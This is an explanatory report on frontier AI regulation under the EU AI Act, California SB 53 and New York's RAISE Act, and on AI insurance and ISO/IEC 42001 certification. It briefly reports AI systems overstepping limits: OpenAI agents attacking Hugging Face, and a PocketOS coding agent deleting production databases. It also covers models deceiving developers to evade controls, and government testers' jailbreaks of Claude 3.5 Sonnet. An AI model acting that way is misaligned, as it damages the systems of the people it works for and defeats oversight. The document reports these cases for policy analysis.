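- It can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The provider has to give access, which can extend to source code (Article 92).
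- It can request that the provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

A provider that ignores such a request, refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a breach of the duties themselves. When setting a fine, the Commission considers any commitments the provider made under the Code. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

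### Publishing a framework in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The law covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

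A large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework covers "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its protections, its use of third-party assessors and the security of its unreleased models. The law sets no minimum for any of them. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

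A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. For most developers, the report does little more than describe the model and its intended uses. A large developer also summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments and states how far third-party evaluators took part. It can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what it has removed and keep the full text for five years. Normally every three months, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services non-public summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

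Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On a plain reading of SB 53, a similar attack that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls and had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count. By contrast, a signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cyberattack.

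The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A large developer must not misstate whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation over a false statement, a missing report or a failure to follow its own framework. The law sets no such penalty for smaller developers, although they have duties under it too.

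Legislators weakened several of these provisions before the bill passed. An earlier draft required yearly third-party audits of whether companies followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors would be available, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law has no audit requirement. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption, and limited some types of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a later Assembly analysis.

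### Registering in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

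New York adds a form of registration. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The company must also pay a share of the department's costs. The statement identifies the company and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners, so the department knows who is responsible for the model. It does not show whether the model is safe. The new office within the department that will oversee the law may matter more than the filing. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can make rules, so New York could later require more detail than the Act does.

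| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations, if developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Who needs a framework | Every signatory with such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
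| Who sees it | The AI Office in full; the public in summary, if necessary | Anyone, with redactions | Anyone, with redactions |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

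The New York penalties are those that the governor announced in December 2025.

Because the thresholds differ, a company with revenue of $2 billion whose largest model was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has duties in the EU but none under either state law. A start-up with revenue of $100 million and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report in California but does not need a framework there. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum penalty in the EU is €300 million, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation.

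### What government testing amounts to

Some developers also let government scientists test their models before release. The AI Security Institute does this testing in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does it in the United States. Both grew out of AI safety institutes that the two governments announced in November 2023, and they have relied on voluntary agreements with companies. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements let the institute test the models and suggest safety improvements, but not block a release.

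Neither body presents its tests as approval. When the UK government set up its institute, it said the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. NIST attaches a notice to many of its publications that naming a commercial product does not imply endorsement.

In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and for how well its safeguards worked. The American team tried publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, and in most cases got answers that the safeguards should have blocked. When the institutes published the results in November, Anthropic had been selling the model for about a month. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time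 and resources. If a developer says only that a government institute tested its model, a buyer therefore can't know whether the results were good, or whether the company changed anything because of them. The buyer would need the institute's report, if one is public, and the version number of the model tested.

### Whether companies can set their own test

The idea behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its recommendations on "trust but verify". On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a long defence of the approach, *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench the wrong measures, but that waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. It proposes that companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards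 and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. The disclosures should then help legislators write better rules. The writers are not detached observers, since one, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 California report and now works at Anthropic, and another has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services.

A company that publishes its own standard can choose one it is sure to meet. SB 53 may encourage this, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. Suppose company A promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have failed to defeat its safeguards. Company B says only that it "may consider" delaying such a release. If both release equally dangerous models without outside tests, only A has broken its framework. A would then have good reason to use B's wording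 in its next framework.

Government checks could offset this, but SB 53 provides little checking. The Act doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General a right to test a model, although the Attorney General has general powers of investigation. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs stronger evaluation. The EU does better here because the Commission can demand the evidence and examine the model. Some states are also turning to private auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that Illinois now requires yearly independent audits under SB 315, and that California has passed SB 813 and AB 1405 to set standards for auditors and register them.

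Companies' promises appear to differ widely. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and who is in charge. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice from any framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

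Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, which leaves a validator with nothing to test. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Like company B, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements under certain conditions if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

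The researchers graded what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it controls a third of its risks. The researchers also looked for the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and adapted their criteria from a method that one of them had helped to propose. The study is more persuasive in showing that companies' frameworks differ widely, and a law that merely requires a framework would accept a wide range of them.

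The grades also apply only to the versions the researchers read. Companies revise these documents, and Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. SB 53 should make such changes easier to spot, because large developers must now publish their reasons for any material change. Anyone relying on a framework should compare the current version with the one in force when the company released the model they use.

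## Getting an insurer to accept the risk

A developer can file a safety framework without any official accepting it, but can buy insurance only if an insurer agrees to take on the risk. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, which gives them a reason for close scrutiny that an assessor working for a fee may lack. How closely they look varies widely between products.

### What the policies pay for

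Munich Re, a German company that also insures other insurers, wrote its first AI policy in 2018 and sells this cover under the name aiSure. In one version, a company that sells an AI tool guarantees its customers a measured level of performance, and Munich Re pays the compensation if the tool falls short. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a seller that guarantees its fraud detector will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two other versions, one for a company's own losses when the AI it uses underperforms and one for lawsuits over AI decisions. A company that screens job applicants with AI could buy the second to cover claims like Derek Mobley's.

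Armilla is an agent that sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Its main product is liability cover, which pays when someone else makes a claim against the client. In January 2026, Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organisation. The policy covers claims over inaccurate output, defamation, leaked data, damage to other people's property, and mistakes by AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as making payments on their own (Armilla AI, 2026). It also covers the cost of defending investigations under AI laws.

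Cowbell, a US cyber insurer, will offer a policy from 1 January 2027 to small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. The policy pays after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing unsafe output, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). It can cover the client's own losses as well as claims by others.

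These differences determine whether a company is paid for a particular loss. Suppose a company's AI agent handles 100,000 invoices a year and pays a $200,000 invoice twice, and the supplier goes bankrupt without returning the extra payment. A guarantee that the agent will handle 99% of invoices correctly pays nothing if it handled 99.5% correctly, however expensive the one mistake was. Armilla's published list deals mainly with claims by third parties, and nobody has made a claim against this company. Cowbell's cover for lost transactions fits much better. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a similar example from Cowbell, in which an agent makes duplicate payments to a supplier that later goes into liquidation.

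| | Munich Re performance guarantee | Armilla liability policy | Cowbell AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | The AI misses an agreed performance level | Someone makes a claim, or a regulator investigates | A defined AI Incident |
| Whose loss it pays | The customers of the AI's seller | Mainly people with claims against the client | The client's own, and claims against it |
| Published limit | €15 million when sold with the insurer Mosaic | $25 million per organisation | None at launch |
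| Published refusals | None for this version | Medical diagnosis and mental-health uses | None at launch |

Cowbell does advertise a $10 million limit, but for a different policy, a cyber product for companies with revenue between $250 million and $1 billion (Cowbell, 2026).

### Applying for cover

An applicant for insurance first has to show the insurer what its AI does and how well. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023) divides Munich Re's assessment into two parts. Prosiegel, who underwrites AI risks for the company in North America, first looks at the process, including the business problem, how the data is prepared, how the model is trained, and the arrangements for monitoring and updating it. The second part covers performance data, including stress tests and how results vary over time and between subsets of cases. For a screening tool, one such subset could be applicants over forty.

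The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reports that Mosaic also wants records comparing a model's past predictions with actual outcomes, so that it can judge whether the promised accuracy is realistic. Such records soon build up for a fraud detector but may not for a hiring tool, because nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

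Cowbell asks different questions, since its clients mostly use AI that other companies built. Bacudo reports that Cowbell scores applicants on three factors: how they monitor their AI tools, how much authority the tools have, and what controls govern their use. Businesses that use Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT can see these factors through software that connects to Cowbell.

Applicants have to answer accurately, because an insurer can often cancel a policy it issued on the basis of a materially false answer. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. But a company that keeps its bias tests under attorney-client privilege, as Workday did, could weaken that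 claim by giving them to an insurer.

### Defining and testing the insured event

The insurer and the applicant then agree on what counts as a failure. This is fairly easy for a tool whose output can be checked against a right answer, such as one that values property and should come within 10% of the sale price. It is harder for a tool that generates text. Munich Re wants the developer of a generative AI tool to tie the evaluation to a single task, restrict the questions users can ask it, and clearly define "hallucination", a false statement that the AI presents as fact.

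To cover discrimination, the insurer and the vendor have to choose a measure of fairness and a threshold. They might agree, for example, that the tool must advance older applicants at no less than 80% of the rate for younger ones. Munich Re points out that researchers have proposed many such measures, that some contradict each other, and that courts do not necessarily use any of them. A vendor could therefore lose a discrimination case even though its tool stayed above 80%, and a policy that pays only when the measure falls below 80% would not cover the loss.

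Technical testing should cover the whole range of inputs or a representative sample of them. If no test set is available, Munich Re accepts continuous testing based on human feedback, subject to scrutiny. An insurer can estimate how often a model might leak private information by simulating many attacks and counting how many succeed. AI agents are harder to assess. Li, an actuary, describes two incidents in which it was hard to reconstruct what an agent had done and why, because the records were thin and the agent's behaviour was not fully predictable.

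Armilla tests a client's models for vulnerabilities before it commits to cover, and checks whether the client's risk framework follows international standards, according to Newsmax. It also includes with each policy a certification of the AI system that it calls independent. A buyer should ask who issues the certification, since Armilla earns money when it sells the policy. Testudo, another agent for Lloyd's insurers, instead promised clients that its policy would involve no "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

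Some insurers give governance documents more weight. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that QBE covers fines under the EU AI Act only for clients that can demonstrate compliance with the Act's governance rules. AIUC bases its prices partly on audits against its own standard, AIUC-1 (Fortune, 2025). A written risk-assessment framework helps in all these reviews as evidence that the applicant has controls. An insurer that reads it and offers cover has judged from the whole application that the risk is worth taking for the premium, but may have formed no view on whether the framework's estimates are right.

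### Working out a price

For example, if an AI tool makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong, and each error costs $40, the insurer can expect 500 errors and a loss of $20,000 a year. It then adds "loadings" for its expenses, its profit and the capital it has to hold in case losses are worse than expected. If the loadings make up 40% of the premium, the premium is about $33,000 ($20,000 ÷ 0.6).

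The 0.5% is an estimate. If the vendor found five errors in a test of 1,000 decisions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.16% and 1.16% (a 95% confidence interval), so the expected loss could be between about $6,500 and $46,500. If it found 500 errors in 100,000 decisions, the range for the expected loss narrows to about $18,000 to $22,000. An applicant with a longer record may therefore get a lower price even though its AI is no better.

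A performance guarantee needs a different calculation, because it pays only when the tool misses the agreed level. Suppose the vendor guarantees an error rate of no more than 0.7% on 100,000 cases a year. If the true rate stays at 0.5% and the errors are independent, the tool will usually make about 455 to 545 errors a year, and there is almost no chance that it will exceed the 700 allowed. The insurer's main risk is therefore that the true rate changes. Prosiegel's slides describe two ways this can happen. The inputs can change, as when a tool trained on applications for office jobs starts to receive applications from nurses. The right answer for the same input can also change, as when fraudsters learn to imitate honest customers.

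If the insurer estimates a 5% chance that the error rate will double from 0.5% to 1%, and it pays only for errors above the threshold, its expected payment is 5% × 300 errors × $40 per error, or $600. Test results can support the 0.5% rate, but the 5% estimate is mostly judgement.

Premiums for standalone AI policies range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, with coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to figures from The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

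### Limits, conditions and renewal

A policy may have a separate limit for AI losses, called a sublimit, that is much lower than the limit on its first page. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of $5 million of cyber cover that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. In many liability policies, the cost of defending a lawsuit also counts towards the limit, which leaves less for damages.

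A policy can also depend on events that the client does not control. Many AI tools run on another company's general-purpose model, which that company can update at any time. Munich Re asks sellers of such tools to monitor their tools more closely. According to *Insuring Generative AI*, Munich Re could pause the cover or change the guaranteed threshold or fee if it expects or detects a significant decline in the underlying model. A customer who chose a tool because of an insured guarantee should ask whether the vendor has to tell them about a pause, since cover could stop just as the tool begins to fail.

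Insurers usually sell cover for a year at a time. At renewal they can raise the price, add exclusions or decline to continue. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that insurers may also narrow cover in ways that are easy to miss, such as a revised definition or a new question on the application form.

Clients who let a policy lapse can lose cover for decisions their AI has already made. Testudo's policy, for example, is "claims-made", which means it covers only claims made while it is in force. If a tool rejects an applicant in 2027, the vendor drops its policy in 2028 and the applicant sues in 2029, the policy would not normally pay unless the vendor had bought an extension for late claims.

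### When many clients fail together

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects ten losses a year, or $10 million. If the failures are independent, the yearly total has a standard deviation of about $3.1 million and will rarely exceed $20 million. If instead all the clients use the same AI model, and it fails for everyone or no one, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion.

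Solvency II requires an insurer to have enough money for all but the worst year in 200. That takes about $19 million if the clients' losses are independent and the full $1 billion if the clients share a model. If premiums supply the expected $10 million and investors want an 8% return on the rest, that capital adds about $720 a year to what each independent client pays, and about $79,000 for each client who shares a model. The expected loss per client is $10,000 either way, so few clients who share a model would buy the policy.

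Real AI risks fall between these two cases. Clients use the same model for different tasks and with different safeguards, so a fault would not hurt all of them equally. But many businesses rely on models from a few developers, and Munich Re's *aiSure* notes that an AI will keep making the same mistake until someone finds and corrects it. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but he was concerned about an error by one AI provider that leads to thousands of claims at once.

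Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no product that publicly offers to cover such a shared failure. They judged ordinary hallucinations insurable because the losses are mostly independent and a contract can cap them. The think tank CSIS is more pessimistic in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). It cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance-industry research group, that generative AI fails several standard tests of insurability, including those for maximum loss and for how much insurers can find out about their clients. The two findings are compatible because Leung and colleagues rated one type of error with a cap on the payout, while the Geneva Association rated generative AI as a whole.

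### Exclusions in ordinary business policies

Before 2026, most business policies did not mention AI, so a client could often claim for a loss that AI had caused. Insurers call this "silent AI" cover. It leaves an insurer with an unknown number of clients who depend on the same model and whose premiums do not reflect that risk. One solution is to exclude losses caused by AI from policies.

Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for January 2026. Each applies to losses that arise out of generative AI:

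- CG 40 47 goes into a general liability policy. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims.
- CG 40 48 goes into the same kind of policy but removes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 goes into policies that cover a company's products and finished work. It removes bodily injury and property damage.

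Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a customer the wrong instructions for installing a washing machine, and the customer's kitchen floods. The shop has no cover for the flood if its policy includes CG 40 47, but it does if the policy includes CG 40 48 instead. Under either form, the shop has no cover if the chatbot defames a rival shop. Verisk defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". The chatbot clearly fits this definition, but lawyers could argue about whether a tool that only scores job applicants does.

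Some insurers have gone much further. W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for claims over any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", which could apply to a claim in which a client's supplier used AI. Leung and colleagues judged that one of Berkley's forms excludes 39 of their 55 threats. They judged that Verisk's forms exclude only three, but they read those forms narrowly and expected a wider effect in practice.

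Fenwick reports that absolute exclusions have appeared in cover for company directors, for people who manage employee benefit plans, and for employment claims. The exclusions for employment claims matter most for hiring tools, because discrimination claims by job applicants normally fall under an employment practices policy. An employer that uses AI screening should therefore read that policy first.

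Cyber insurers have tended to add cover for AI rather than exclude it, but their policies are usually written with an intruder in mind. In April 2026 an AI coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the company's production databases in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine notes that when an agent does this with valid credentials, there has been no break-in and perhaps no event that the policy covers. To reduce disputes over such cases, Armilla and the insurer Chaucer sell a cyber policy and an AI policy designed to fit together. Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* explains that the cyber policy covers breaches and system outages, while the AI policy covers errors by the AI where no cyber event has occurred.

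It is hard to tell how many businesses have lost cover. The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions during the year, and PYMNTS names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the companies that asked. But approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion and does not require it to. AIG, for example, told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to AI Central.

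Other figures don't show how many policies actually contain an exclusion either. One law firm estimates that ISO forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies, but each insurer decides whether to use the exclusions, so this shows only how far they could spread. Testudo's co-founder predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but he sells cover that replaces what they remove. A company therefore has to check its own policies.

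### How frontier developers pay for losses

The largest AI developers reportedly have far less insurance than they might need. CSIS puts OpenAI's cover at roughly $300 million, based on press reports. It also says that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and that the company has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. That settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover. California's SB 53 counts damage above $1 billion as a catastrophe, so $300 million would pay for less than a third of the smallest financial catastrophe under that law.

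Paying for losses from one's own funds is called self-insurance. A more formal version is a "captive", an insurance company that a business sets up to insure itself. Fenwick suggests captives to companies whose ordinary policies exclude AI. A captive can be a sensible way to set money aside, but it provides no outside check on the owner's risk assessment, because the owner is both insurer and client. A developer that says its AI risks are "insured" should be able to say whether another company has agreed to bear them.

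### What a yes or a no tells other people

When an insurer accepts an AI risk, it agrees to pay defined losses, up to a limit, at a price. Its acceptance is valuable to a customer who might suffer those losses, but it is weaker evidence that the AI is safe, because an insurer can make money on a dangerous product by charging enough. An insurer can also accept a client it knows little about if it has hundreds of others with unrelated risks, or if it wants to win business in a growing market. Munich Re's head of AI insurance told Newsmax that the AI insurance market could outgrow cyber insurance, and that prospect gives insurers a reason to sign up clients early.

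Losses above the limit don't affect the price either. Suppose tool A has a 1% yearly chance of causing $25 million in damage, and tool B has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion. Under a policy with a $25 million limit, the insurer's expected payment is $250,000 for both, so it would charge the two vendors about the same, although the expected damage from tool B is 80 times greater. The premium also doesn't reflect harms that nobody can claim for, such as many small errors that victims never notice.

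A refusal is just as hard to interpret. Testudo said it would not cover companies that sell AI products as a service. According to Big “I”, this is because such companies can already get cover for technology errors. Testudo could therefore refuse a vendor like Workday without looking at its tool. An insurer might also refuse a start-up that has an accurate model but no record of past predictions for an underwriter to check. The applicant should ask for the reason, since better data might change the decision for the start-up but not for the vendor.

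Anyone who relies on a vendor's insurance should ask for the policy wording, including the limit, sublimits and exclusions, and find out who is insured. A vendor's liability insurer will not normally defend an employer that applicants sue for using the vendor's tool.

### Insurers as private regulators

CSIS argues that insurers could become some of the most effective safety regulators in the United States. Insurers have played a similar role before. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and states and cities turned its model codes into law. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which opened in 1959, and carmakers have long designed their vehicles with its crash tests in mind. In principle, an insurer offers a lower premium or better terms to clients that take precautions, and clients that want cover take them. Insurers can also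 change their requirements at the next renewal, much faster than a legislature can pass a law.

This works only if the insurer knows which precautions reduce losses and can check that a client has taken them. Fire insurers had many fires to learn from, but AI insurers have few claims so far, and most of them can't see how their clients use AI. CSIS accepts that insurers are now mostly "regulating by withdrawal", meaning that they exclude AI from coverage instead of setting standards for it. It also acknowledges the objection that insurers answer to their owners and weren't elected to set safety rules.

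Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and CSIS gives two accounts of it. In one passage, CSIS says that insurers' requirements determined how companies practiced cybersecurity, and in another that the market matured without the verification insurers needed to reduce risk as well as price it. Research on cyber insurance supports the second account better.

*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) examines how insurers set prices, using the policies, application questionnaires and pricing schedules they filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, others adjusted it for the client's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones adjusted it for particular security controls. Under the simpler schedules, a company would have saved nothing on its premium by improving its security. The study shows how insurers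 planned to charge, but not how their clients responded.

In *The Technologization of Insurance* (2021), Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham examined the newer tools insurers use to scan and score their clients. They interviewed sixty people in the cyber-insurance field, attended industry conferences and analysed a data set from a company that supplies risk data. They concluded that the tools had changed how insurers worked but had a largely symbolic effect on clients' security. Interviews are better evidence of what insurers do than of how many breaches they prevent, so the study does not prove that insurance had no effect on security.

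A more encouraging study, *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared organisations' answers to security questionnaires with their later insurance claims. Those that used automated tools to enforce secure settings on their computers were about six times less likely to have an incident than those that did not. Companies that do this are probably careful in other ways too, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. The study shows that claims data can help to identify useful precautions once there are enough claims, but it doesn't show that insurance persuaded anyone to adopt the tools.

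Insurers are therefore most likely to improve AI safety where errors are frequent, measurable and fairly cheap, which is where Munich Re says its product fits best. They would learn little from experience about a catastrophe that has never happened. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system, to give insurers more data, and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb. Within a few years, the database could help underwriters price the risk of duplicate payments or biased rankings. The backstop would pay victims of a disaster, but insurers relieved of the largest losses would have less reason to demand precautions, unless the government attached its own conditions.

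## Getting certified: the organisation or the product

An insurer's decision mainly benefits its client, but a company can show a certificate to every buyer. The best-known certificate for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which Workday, Dayforce and Anthropic have announced earning. It covers how an organisation manages AI. A newer certificate, AIUC-1, covers a particular AI agent and requires that the agent be tested.

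### Setting the scope

ISO/IEC 42001 is a "management system" standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. It requires a company to have policies, assign responsibilities, keep records and review its own work regularly. The company first decides which of its activities the system will cover. The text of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), allows an "organisation" to be one part of a larger company, in which case "top management" means the people who run that part. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that the scope can be a single department.

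Suppose a software vendor sells one tool that screens job applicants and another that schedules meetings. The vendor could get only its scheduling team certified and truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although no auditor has looked at how it manages the screening tool. Starting with one team can be sensible, but an employer buying the screening tool would get no assurance from the certificate.

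The company also has to identify its role. The vendor is a developer and provider of the screening tool, and an employer that buys it is a user. Some companies are both, as Workday is when it uses its own tools to hire staff. A certificate for a company's use of AI doesn't cover how it builds AI for others.

According to AIQI Consortium, a new organisation may be able to get certified before it is fully operational if it can show that suitable policies and procedures are in place. A first certificate may therefore be based on only a few months of records.

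### From a risk to a control

The company then sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. Clause 6.1.2 of the standard requires a documented method for assessing risks against those criteria. According to the software vendor Cyberday, the method must produce repeatable and valid results and estimate how likely each event is and how it would affect the organisation, individuals and society. The standard does not specify a method. Speeki, another vendor, notes that a company can use words, scores or full numerical estimates as long as it is consistent.

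Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment, which means deciding what to do about the risks. The company chooses its controls, compares them with the 38 listed in Annex A of the standard, and can add its own. SureCloud describes the Annex A list as divided into nine areas. The company records which controls it included or excluded, and why, in a statement of applicability.

Clause 6.1.4 requires a separate assessment of the AI system's impact on people and society. The *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025) from ISOQAR, a British certification body, advises companies to consider the effects of each intended use and each reasonably foreseeable misuse, including effects on rights such as non-discrimination. The screening-tool vendor would have to consider the harm to rejected applicants even if they were unlikely to sue.

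For example, the vendor might use the British government toolkit's scoring method and decide to treat any risk that scores above 10 out of 25. It rates the risk that its tool disadvantages older applicants at 3 for likelihood and 4 for severity, for a score of 12. It therefore tests every new version for differences between age groups, and lists the matching Annex A controls in its statement of applicability. With the tests in place, it lowers the likelihood to 2. The score falls to 8, and the vendor accepts the remaining risk.

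### The audit and the following three years

The certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine records to see whether people follow the documents. Aona AI, which sells a template for the statement of applicability, says that auditors ask for the statement early, plan the audit from it and test a sample of the controls. In the example above, the auditors might pick two recent versions of the screening tool and ask for the results of the age tests.

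A sample can miss problems. If a company has completed 200 risk assessments, ten of them badly, and the auditors read ten at random, there is about a 59% chance that they see none of the bad ones. Auditors usually improve on these odds by choosing assessments of the riskiest systems, but they do not read every assessment.

A failure to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity. The Swiss certifier SQS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* states that SQS sets a deadline for correcting nonconformities and cannot issue or extend a certificate until the company has corrected them. The general rules for certifiers, in ISO/IEC 17021-1, are less strict about minor nonconformities and let the certifier issue a certificate once it has accepted the company's plan to fix them. A buyer who wants to know whether a company still had minor nonconformities when it was certified has to ask for the audit report.

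The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter "surveillance" audit, and do a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* describes this cycle for its own certificate. The certifier can also suspend the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope. But a company that releases a new version every month will release about twelve between annual visits, and the auditors may never look at most of them.

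### What the auditors ask of a risk assessment

The consultancy CertPro's *ISO 42001 Risk Management* describes what auditors look for. They question lists of risks that don't name a particular AI system. They expect documented thresholds, because they cannot otherwise tell whether the company decided consistently. They also compare the treatment plan with the statement of applicability, and CertPro lists mismatches between the two among the most common findings.

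In the screening example, the auditors would check that the vendor had set its limit of 10, that its teams used the same scale, and that it had introduced the tests it promised. They would object if two teams gave likelihoods of 2 and 3 on the same evidence, or if the last two versions had no test results. But if everyone at the vendor gives a likelihood of 2, meaning a probability of 5–20%, when the true probability is 40%, the paperwork is consistent and the auditors may find nothing wrong.

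A good auditor may challenge a risk rating that looks too low, and can ask for the evidence and report that there isn't enough. It is much harder to show that the rating is wrong. Although Cyberday's summary of clause 6.1.2 includes the word "valid", the standard prescribes no method and does not require the company to compare its past ratings with what later happened. ISO/IEC also note in their definition of a control that it may not always have the intended effect, so confirming that a control exists does not confirm that it works.

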